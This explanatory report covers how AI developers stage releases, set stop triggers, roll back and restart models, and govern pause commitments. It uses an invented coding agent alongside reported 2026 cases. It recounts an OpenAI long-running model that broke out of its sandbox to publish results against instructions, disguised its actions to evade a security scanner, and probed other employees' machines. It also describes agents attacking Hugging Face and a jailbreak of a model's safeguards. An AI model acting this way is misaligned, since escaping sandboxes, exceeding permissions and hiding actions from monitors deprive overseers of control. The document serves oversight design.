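The cost of a slow response depends on the size of the stage:

expected failures = failure rate × sessions a day × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

The times are in days. Detection time is the detection delay defined earlier. Decision time runs from recognising the failure to ordering an action, and execution time is how long the action takes to reach every user.

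Suppose the coding agent deletes data without permission in 1 of every 100,000 sessions. The company takes three days to recognise the problem, 20 hours to decide on a rollback and four hours to carry it out, a total of four days.

| Stage of the invented release | Sessions a day | Expected failures in four days |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| Limited outside access | 20,000 | 0.8 |
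| Wider outside access | 200,000 | 8 |
| General access | 2,000,000 | 80 |

A company that has coped well with its early stages may therefore have a response that is far too slow for the last one.

The formula also shows which delay is worth shortening. Under general access, the agent causes 20 failures a day.

| Improvement | Failures avoided, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Execution takes 35 seconds instead of four hours | 3.3 |
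| Decision takes one hour instead of 20 | 15.8 |
| Detection takes one day instead of three | 40 |

Each of the six actions changes a different part of the calculation. Removing a permission lowers the failure rate, restricting users lowers the number of sessions, and restoring the earlier version replaces the current failure rate with that version's. The company can therefore take a quick partial action while it considers a slower one. If it requires users to approve every deletion as soon as it recognises the problem, and they refuse nine in ten of the bad ones, the remaining 24 hours produce two failures instead of 20.

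The formula somewhat overstates the harm if the company moves users back gradually. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours. If a rollback of that length moved users at an even pace, the average user would keep the faulty version for 12 hours, and the hypothetical agent would cause ten failures during the rollback instead of 20.

The formula understates the harm if the failure rate rises. Suppose attackers learn how to provoke the deletions and tell each other, so that the rate doubles every day. The four days would then produce 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 300 failures. The formula also omits damage that continues after the rollback, such as faulty code that customers have already built into their products. The company has to search its logs for the affected sessions and tell those customers, which may take longer than the rollback.

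### Automatic triggers and triggers that need a person

O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic action when a failure spreads quickly or when a developer wants to be sure of keeping an earlier commitment. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. People should also be able to act when the thresholds miss a problem or the decision needs careful thought. For instance, security staff sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to find out who it is.

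The invented company can make the choice by comparing costs. If an alarm goes off and the company acts at once, users bear the cost of the action until somebody has checked the alarm. If the company waits for the check, customers bear the cost of the failure, provided there is one. Automatic action is cheaper when

chance that the alarm is real × damage per hour > cost of the action per hour

Suppose that one alarm in five is real and that a real failure costs customers $200,000 an hour. Waiting after an alarm then costs $40,000 an hour on average. Removing the agent's permission to delete files costs users $10,000 an hour, so the company should do it automatically. Withdrawing the agent costs $150,000 an hour, so a person should first check whether the alarm is real. If it is, withdrawing the agent costs less than letting the failure continue.

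The comparison assumes that the company can reverse the action as soon as it finds that the alarm was false. If the agent takes a day to restart, a false alarm causes a full day of disruption, and the case for automatic action is much weaker. The company's trigger for missing logs can be automatic, even though it blocks every new session, because engineers can lift the block within minutes.

Many triggers can combine the two approaches. The system removes one permission immediately. A person then has 30 minutes to decide on any broader action, which goes ahead unless they show that the alarm is false. The company's trigger for unauthorised deletions works this way, but without the immediate first step. This default also prevents delay when an engineer is asleep or unsure, though someone on duty overnight still needs the authority to act.

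OpenAI's Control Room blocks further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that this excludes the time taken to detect a problem and decide to stop. It adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. In the invented example, a stop this fast would reduce the failures that occur during execution to less than a hundredth of one, but nearly 77 of the 80 failures would still occur because of the earlier delays.

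Control Room also refuses all requests if it fails, which is safe but can disrupt service. If the invented company's stop system were down 0.1 percent of the time, the agent would turn away about 2,000 sessions a day under general access. OpenAI began with research staff, who can usually wait for a service to return. The Insider reports that the refusal rule already covered research on frontier models and would extend to other research within days. A company whose customers use its agent in emergencies would need a fallback before adopting the same rule.

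### What gets in the way of a rollback

"Restore the earlier version" sounds like one step, but a version has several parts. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes the configuration of an AI system as

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

where k is the code, d the data, f the rules that turn data into inputs for the model, θ the model's weights, p the prompts and e the computing environment. The system's behaviour depends on all of them together, so anyone who wants the old behaviour back has to restore all of them.

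Suppose an update to the coding agent changed the model, the system prompt, a search tool and the format of the notes the agent keeps about each project. The old and new versions of these four parts can be combined in 16 ways, and the company has tested only two, all old and all new. An engineer who restores only the old model creates a third, untested combination. The old model would receive instructions about a search tool it has never used, and might be unable to read notes written since the update. The company can avoid untested combinations by storing the four parts as one numbered package and restoring them together. It can also have the new version save its notes in both formats until the stage ends, so that the old version can read them after a rollback.

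*Governed Capability Evolution* notes that canary releases and similar methods were designed for stateless web services, which keep no memory between requests. It adds a check, before each upgrade, that rollback, fallback and safe stopping will still work with the new version. In its robot simulation, rollback succeeded in 79.8 percent of the cases in which a new version's behaviour drifted after activation. The figure may not apply to a coding agent, but a failure in one rollback out of five would matter. If each failed rollback left the invented company's new version in general access for two more days, the expected harm would rise by an average of eight failures.

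The old version may also be unsafe. OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to a version that employees said was sycophantic too. Alenezi notes that a configuration that once met its requirements can stop meeting them because the world around it has changed. For example, attackers may have learned how to exploit an old software library since the company last used it.

The invented company keeps 10 percent of its users on the reference version, which gives it current evidence about how that version behaves, but it still has to compare the two versions' failures before rolling back. Suppose the new version deletes data in 1 session in 100,000 and the reference version exposes a password in 1 in 40,000. Under general access, a rollback would replace 20 deletions a day with 50 exposed passwords, so the company would do better to remove the new version's permission to delete data. A full rollback would also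 increase the reference version's traffic tenfold, and the company needs enough servers ready to handle it.

Withdrawing a model also becomes harder over time as customers come to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on either. Once businesses have built a model into their own products, withdrawing it may break their applications or drive them to a competitor, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths.

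Contracts can add to the pressure. If the invented company guarantees that the agent will be available 99.9 percent of the time, it can be out of service for only 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and one four-hour suspension would breach the guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for such cases, so that a contract doesn't push a developer into restoring a dangerous model. They also advise developers to:

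- settle refunds before release, so that their cost doesn't influence the decision to stop
- require customers in safety-critical work to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff
- keep a list of those customers and contact them first

They concede that some customers will neglect their fallbacks whatever the contract requires.

Finally, an agent may be partway through a task when it is stopped. If it has moved half of a customer's database to a new server, stopping may leave the customer worse off than letting it finish. Work may also continue after the stop. CIOL notes that a research process may keep running after Control Room has cut off its access to the model. Similarly, a script that the coding agent had already started could keep deleting files after the agent had stopped. The plan should specify which commands to end at once, which to let finish,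 and how to tell users what remains half done.

### Rehearsals

A team can easily find most of these obstacles by attempting a rollback when nothing is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff on the most likely and the most serious events. They would include unfamiliar events, for which staff need general measures of severity, temporary steps to take while they investigate, and someone to call.

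The invented company's trigger for false reports allows four hours for a rollback. In the first drill, during staff use, the engineer on call takes 50 minutes to decide, and the rollback takes another five hours and ten minutes. The servers for the old version take three hours to start, and the engineer doesn't have permission to change the system prompt. The company then keeps some of those servers running and gives the engineer permission. The second drill takes three hours in total, three hours less than the first. At the rate assumed above, that saving would prevent two or three failures under general access.

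A few successful drills are weak evidence that rollbacks will work. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent. After a year of weekly drills without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Weekly drills are practical if each one moves only 1 percent of users to the old version and back. These small drills don't test whether the old version's servers can handle all users, so the company also needs at least one full rollback in each stage, at a busy hour. The first full drill should come early, because staff and early users will tolerate it more readily than paying customers.

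Some drills should test the stop system itself. An engineer can switch the stop system off without warning, check that the agent refuses new requests, and then check that service returns correctly. Other drills should begin with a vague report that matches no named trigger, because an engineer who has only practised the written procedures may not know what to do when none of them applies.

### OpenAI's long-running model

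OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the fullest public account of a pause and restart. It concerns an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May 2026 that this model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry.

OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored their use. The model then behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. When it met a barrier, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

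In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's rules asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing its method. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, so pausing the model could not undo the disclosure. Six later record-breaking entries cite the submission, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

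In another case, the model tried to retrieve successful private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised part of what it was doing and told the user that this was to avoid the scanner. OpenAI's existing controls judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these and made four changes:

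- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models became worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity, then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

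The sequence is sensible, and the small first stage served its purpose. But the account omits how many situations OpenAI replayed, what share of the unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and what result would have kept the model offline. "Considerably more" could mean that the share caught rose from 20 to 50 percent or from 60 to 99 percent.

The severity of the misses is also debatable. In one, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Nothing serious happened in either case, partly through luck. The invented company would record both as near misses, and someone who rated them by what could have happened might not call them minor.

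### Re-entry conditions

The invented company can turn the sequence into conditions that it writes before the release begins. Suppose it has stopped wider outside access because the agent deleted a customer's data. Its original re-entry condition required engineers to find the cause and the corrected version to repeat the task 1,000 times. The company now replaces it with these:

| What the company needs to know | Invented condition for restarting |
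|---|---|
| Have engineers found the cause? | They can make the faulty version repeat the deletion |
| Has the correction worked? | The corrected version completes the same task 30,000 times in a sandbox with no unauthorised deletion |
| Does it work in similar cases? | An engineer who did not work on the correction writes 50 variations, and the version completes each one 600 times with no unauthorised deletion |
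| Has the correction caused a new fault? | The version passes every test from the earlier gates again |
| Would the monitor catch a repeat? | In a replay, it flags at least 95 percent of repeated attempts, and an outsider rates each miss by the worst it could have caused |
| Where does the release resume? | One stage earlier, with the count of clean sessions back at zero |
| What happens if it fails again? | A second deletion from the same cause ends the release of that version |

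The condition about the monitor should count only the runs in which the agent attempts the harmful action again. OpenAI notes that a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. Suppose the invented company replays 20 past failures ten times each. The agent attempts the harmful action again in 60 of the 200 runs, and the monitor flags 51 of those attempts. The monitor has caught 85 percent and should fail the condition. If the company counted every run without an undetected failure as a success, it would report 191 out of 200, or 95.5 percent, and restart the release.

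O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a formal process for authorising a restart, with extensive testing and preferably outside auditors. They compare it with trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines, which three drug companies paused when participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the products were responsible. In such trials, a safety board investigates and can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing, and a developer should keep the same three options open. If nobody can correct a model that could cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer decommission it.

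Gradual restarts have become common. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The company first restored a more limited way for models to run code, then reviewed each research job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

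The invented company would find its own conditions hard to keep. Returning to limited outside access means another 15 days there and 15 more in wider outside access before general access can begin. Managers will want to skip some of that, especially if the correction is a single line of code. The company keeps customers on the reference version while the corrected one repeats the stages, because the wait is easier to accept if they have something to use.

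### Fixing only the last failure

A developer under pressure to restart is likely to focus on the failure that caused the stop. OpenAI did this with its package service in July 2026, and agents soon found another way out.

The restart of Fable 5 carried a similar risk. The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter on the behaviour in that report, and Financial Express reports that the filter stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time. This is good evidence about that technique but weak evidence about others. If attackers used five techniques equally often, a filter that stopped 99 percent of attempts with one and 60 percent with each of the other four would stop about 68 percent overall. Anthropic also had other safeguards. It argued that the reported technique exposed no ability unique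 to its strongest models, since less capable models could find the same software flaws. If so, the original danger was smaller than the government's response implied.

But the new filter also blocked more legitimate coding requests than before. A filter that blocked everything would meet a re-entry condition that required only a high success rate. The hypothetical company should therefore also limit false alarms, for example by requiring that the filter block no more than 1 in 200 harmless requests.

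Engineers can avoid too narrow a correction by describing the failure more generally before they start to fix it. For example, "the agent deleted a folder whose name contained a space" leads them to correct the handling of spaces, while "the agent deleted something without checking that it had the right target" leads them to look at accounts, databases and backups too. The more general description takes longer to test, and it can be so broad that no version would ever pass. The 50 variations in the re-entry conditions are a compromise, and they work best if the people correcting the agent don't see them beforehand.

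The search should also cover everywhere else the company runs similar models. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the day it recognised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The new safeguards applied to staff use of one model, but not to the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack. In both cases, models kept looking for a way around a sandbox. A re-entry condition requiring engineers to check every environment for this behaviour before staff got the model back might have led them to the tests sooner.

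## Who decides, and what makes the commitment hold

The hypothetical company's plan lets the on-call engineer stop a stage, but it does not yet specify who may overrule the engineer or approve a restart. Managers who want to skip stages after a rollback will try to exploit that gap first.

### Five places to put the power to stop

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Sees a failure first and knows how to stop it | Gains most from continuing |
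| Separate safety group | Knows the system and has no launch target | Company leaders usually appoint its members and can overrule them |
| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets rarely and depends on managers for information |
| Outside evaluator | Has no stake in the launch | Sees what the developer chooses to show, and usually can only advise |
| Regulator | Can compel a developer to stop | Needs a law that grants the power, and may use it bluntly |

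A product team's incentives can differ greatly from the public's even if everyone on the team is honest. Suppose a release manager earns a $40,000 bonus for opening general access on time, and would lose $100,000 in later pay if a serious failure followed. The manager gains by opening on time unless the chance of such a failure exceeds 40 percent. If opening on time is worth $200,000 to the company, and a serious failure would cost the company and its customers $5,000,000, opening is worthwhile overall only if the chance is below 4 percent.

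Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so it cannot veto or "filibuster" a launch. A board committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

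The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. These powers affect who examines a risk, but someone else still has to act on the reviewers' findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the idea but writes that the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A regulator can be much more forceful. The US export controls of June 2026 cut off every user of two Anthropic models at once, including people the order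 did not cover.

Since each holder has a different weakness, the invented company makes a stage easy to stop and harder to restart. The engineer on call, the head of security and the head of customer support can each order a stop alone. Suppose each of them would overlook a real danger 30 percent of the time and order a needless stop 5 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all three overlook the danger in fewer than 3 percent of cases, while at least one orders a needless stop in about 14 percent. The company can accept that many needless stops because it can reverse each one within hours. To restart a stage, the release manager and someone outside the product team must agree that the re-entry conditions hold.

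### The medical model

Medical trials have long used independent data monitoring committees. A committee usually consists of a few doctors and a statistician who have no financial interest in the treatment and no part in running the trial. Before the trial begins, they agree on a charter that sets out when they will meet, which data they will see and what results might lead them to recommend stopping. In a blinded trial, only the committee and the statisticians who serve it see the results for each treatment separately. This prevents the sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, from interpreting early results too optimistically.

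In December 2006 such a committee was overseeing a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer cholesterol drug, in about 15,000 patients. It found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer did so almost immediately and stopped developing the drug, although it had spent roughly $800 million on it.

The committee could only recommend. Sponsors generally follow such advice because ethics committees and drug regulators would ask why they hadn't, and the company can't sell the drug without a regulator's approval. An AI developer that set up a similar committee without such outside oversight could ignore its advice.

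The comparison fails in other ways too:

- A trial compares two randomly chosen groups on outcomes that its designers named beforehand, whereas the worst failure in a release may be one that nobody named.
- The drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may change a model every two weeks.
- Committees often meet months apart. Under general access, the hypothetical coding agent could cause 20 failures a day while the members looked for a date.
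- Engineers can't stay blind to the results, because they need to see failures to fix them.
- Patients agree to take part in a trial. Nobody asked Hugging Face.

The invented company had no such board when it set its thresholds, but it can still use the same charter. It appoints three outsiders, pays them the same whatever they recommend, and gives them failure counts directly from the monitoring system. They meet before each gate and before any restart after a serious failure, and the company needs at least two of their three votes to proceed. The staff still decide when to make an urgent stop.

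### What developers have promised

Of the documents large developers publish, frontier safety frameworks come closest to written triggers. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. The High level is a gate, because a model that reaches it may not go to users until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The table shows which parts of a complete trigger this halt includes for cyberattacks.

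| Part of a trigger | OpenAI's version | Could two strangers apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Partly; they might disagree about "many" and "hardened" |
| Stage | Development, whatever the plans for release | Yes |
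| Data | Automated tests, with deeper studies if the advisory group asks for them | Partly |
| Period | Before each covered release, and at a suitable point in development if OpenAI expects severe risk | Partly |
| Threshold | Preset scores that indicate a possible crossing, then a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence | No |
| Action | Halt further development | Mostly, though "development" could include safety research |
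| Deadline | None, though the group can hurry an urgent case | No |
| Who acts | The chief executive or a designee, on the group's advice | Yes |
| Re-entry condition | OpenAI has specified a Critical standard and judges its safeguards sufficient | No, because OpenAI names no result |

OpenAI did better on the action and the person responsible than on the threshold and the deadline, which would force a decision at a particular moment.

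Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels. As quoted by METR, these are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". One of them concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind defines this level by an observation but gives no number, and in its 2025 text it says a response may involve a hold on deployment or development. Meta used firmer wording, writing "we will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if Meta cannot reduce the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

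OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI required a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and a competitor's filter stopped 80 percent, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 81 percent, so the least careful developer would largely set the standard for the others.

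In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54 percent, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

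Developers scored low on several parts of a trigger. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven developers scored zero on internal audit.

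The percentages reflect whether a commitment was present in the document, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this may not match its quality or what the company does. Scoring also involved judgement. The team works at SaferAI, and the standard they applied comes from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so a reader who rejects that proposal will give the totals less weight. The scores also predate the largest change to the highest-ranked framework.

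### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define the next level's tests before it trained models that reached the current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Together, these promises were a reasonable pre-commitment, because the company would know what counted as too dangerous before it had such a model to sell.

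Anthropic dropped the promise about definitions first. It explained in 2025 that it had done so because dangerous capabilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, and that it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. The explanation is plausible, since a model can become good at hacking long before it is good at biology. But the company could have promised to define the next threshold for each capability separately.

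In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

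There is a serious argument for this. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, dangerous models still arrive, and the careful developer has less influence over how they arrive. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic could have written the condition into its pledge. Outsiders will also struggle to check the new condition, because they cannot see companies' unreleased models.

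Anthropic's chief executive gives a broader assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He believes that it is possible to build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This makes stopping depend on a belief, and nobody outside the company can observe when that belief changes.

Fortune (2025) reports a similar change at OpenAI, which had said it would not release a model posing more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium", saying they had played no practical part in its work. In the same revision, it shifted priority from safety drills to continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

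### Three stops in 2026

Developers did stop in 2026, sometimes at considerable expense. Whether a rule written beforehand required them to is a separate matter.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's two-week pause in some reinforcement learning to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have such capabilities. Its framework required a halt at that level, but OpenAI did not cite that rule, and some Astra training continued in environments that met its new security requirements. The rule is loose enough that OpenAI may have decided a possible crossing did not count, or that the new requirements were the standard the framework lacked for the Critical level.

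OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was still preparing the new version. A promise to write a rule later needs its own deadline, such as a lower capability score at which work stops until the rule is written.

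In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company had named the relevant kinds of behaviour in advance. An appendix to its framework lists trying to escape a container and lying to appease a user as evidence against a model's alignment, and in 2025 OpenAI had said that deception could block a launch. But it had not published a rate above which such behaviour would be too common. The researchers prevailed this time, but if the chief executive had disagreed, they could not have pointed to a published limit that the model had exceeded.

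Anthropic's delay of 30 November had the weakest connection to a rule. By then the company's policy no longer contained its old pause pledge. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first main phase of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had triggered it. Anthropic used the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company held back the general release of new advanced models.

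The condition for ending the delay is equally open. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when training starts. The post does concede one piece of evidence, which is that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus carries legal risk.

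Anthropic announced one real rule on the same day. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model, which they may still use for safety and security work. The length of the wait is fixed, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the wait absurdly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and far more powerful AI, in which case the rule would add 84 days in total.

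### Fixed rules or judgement

All three stops were mostly matters of judgement, so developers can apparently stop without a rule that forces them to. But the public is more likely to hear about a stop than about a meeting at which a company considered stopping and carried on. The known decisions to carry on are discouraging. OpenAI's staff relied on judgement when they launched the sycophantic GPT-4o, and again in June 2026 when they let the cybersecurity test continue.

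Critics of fixed rules point out that a rule can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose the invented company's reviewers record the 26th false report of the week, and an engineer then finds that 15 of them came from a fault in the command log. The trigger would still return every outside user to the previous version. A written plan can allow for this by treating its rules as a minimum. Anyone with authority may stop sooner than the rule requires, but stopping later requires a written reason and a signature from someone outside the product team. The company would lose some flexibility, mainly because it could no longer continue past a trigger without explaining why.

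A stopping rule also gives a company an incentive to test less. If 26 confirmed false reports force a rollback, a manager can avoid the rollback by cutting the reviewers' sample from 3,500 sessions a week to 1,000. If a bad version made false reports in 1 percent of sessions, reviewers would then find only about ten, and the trigger would almost never fire. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of testing and treat a missed test as a failed one. The company would still have an incentive to let reviewers work carelessly, but failures planted in the sample would expose that.

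Teams may game thresholds even when they run the tests. The invented company's test for temporary files has a 10 percent chance of passing an unacceptable version. If engineers submit ten slightly different but equally unacceptable versions, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will pass by luck. The engineers need not be dishonest, because to them this looks like ordinary trial and error. The company can record every attempt, require a second pass on new data after any failure, and keep some tests secret from the people who train the model.

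Judgement can be gamed too. An executive deciding under pressure can choose which experts to consult and which comparison to emphasise, and this leaves fewer traces than resubmitting a version ten times. Fixed rules therefore seem better for the failures a company can define. Unforeseen failures still require judgement, and the catch-all triggers at least make somebody exercise it by a deadline.

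### Making a commitment harder to break

A company can abandon private triggers without outsiders knowing, but if it publishes them, customers and journalists can compare what it promised with what it did. Publishing everything can help attackers, because one who knows that a filter's alarm goes off at five failures in 100 may stop at four. The invented company can publish the failure criteria, actions and deadlines, and withhold the details of detection. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full plan, a short code that would change if even one letter of the plan did. An auditor who later receives the plan can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

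Dated versions make gradual changes visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision isn't a bad sign in a new field, and the changelog at least shows when the pause pledge disappeared. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification. They add that, without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell such cases from sensible adaptation. The invented company also applies a revision only from the next stage onwards, unless the revision makes a trigger stricter.

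Every override should leave a record that the person who signs it would be willing to defend. The invented company uses this form:

> For each override, we will record which trigger fired and when, what action it required, what we are doing instead and why, and what evidence would show that this decision is wrong. We will also record the names of the manager who asked for the override and the person outside the product team who agreed to it. The override ends after seven days unless both sign again. We will publish a summary within 30 days.

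The plan is probably working if managers override one trigger in ten, but if they override eight in ten, either the thresholds are badly set or the commitment has become a formality.

An outside auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules. Suppose triggers fired 40 times in a year and the company missed the deadline in eight cases. An auditor who takes the list of firings from the monitoring system and examines ten at random has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight. If the company chooses the sample instead, it could leave out the missed deadlines every year. Zvi doubts that audits will have any consequences, and a critical report does accomplish little without consequences. The company could promise in its customers' contracts to suspend the next stage after a failed audit, so that going ahead anyway would breach the contracts.

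### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law mostly requires large developers to write safety policies and follow them, but lets the developers decide most of the content. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with", and publish a framework covering, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

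A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer could replace "We will stop within four hours of the 26th failure," which is easy to violate, with "we may consider a pause," which is almost impossible to violate. The fine is also small for a successful product. If the hypothetical coding agent's 400,000 customers each paid $100 a month, $1 million would be less than one day's revenue.

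Developers may also have a separate policy for legal compliance. Zvi observes that Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise covers its legal duties, while its *Preparedness Framework* describes its broader approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An outsider therefore has to read both to know what would make OpenAI stop.

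New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published safety policies, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must therefore set the next threshold in writing before reaching it, much as Anthropic promised in 2023. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

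In its legal framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to publish important changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Those conditions are effectively failure criteria, and they would become triggers if OpenAI added an action, a deadline and a responsible person to each.

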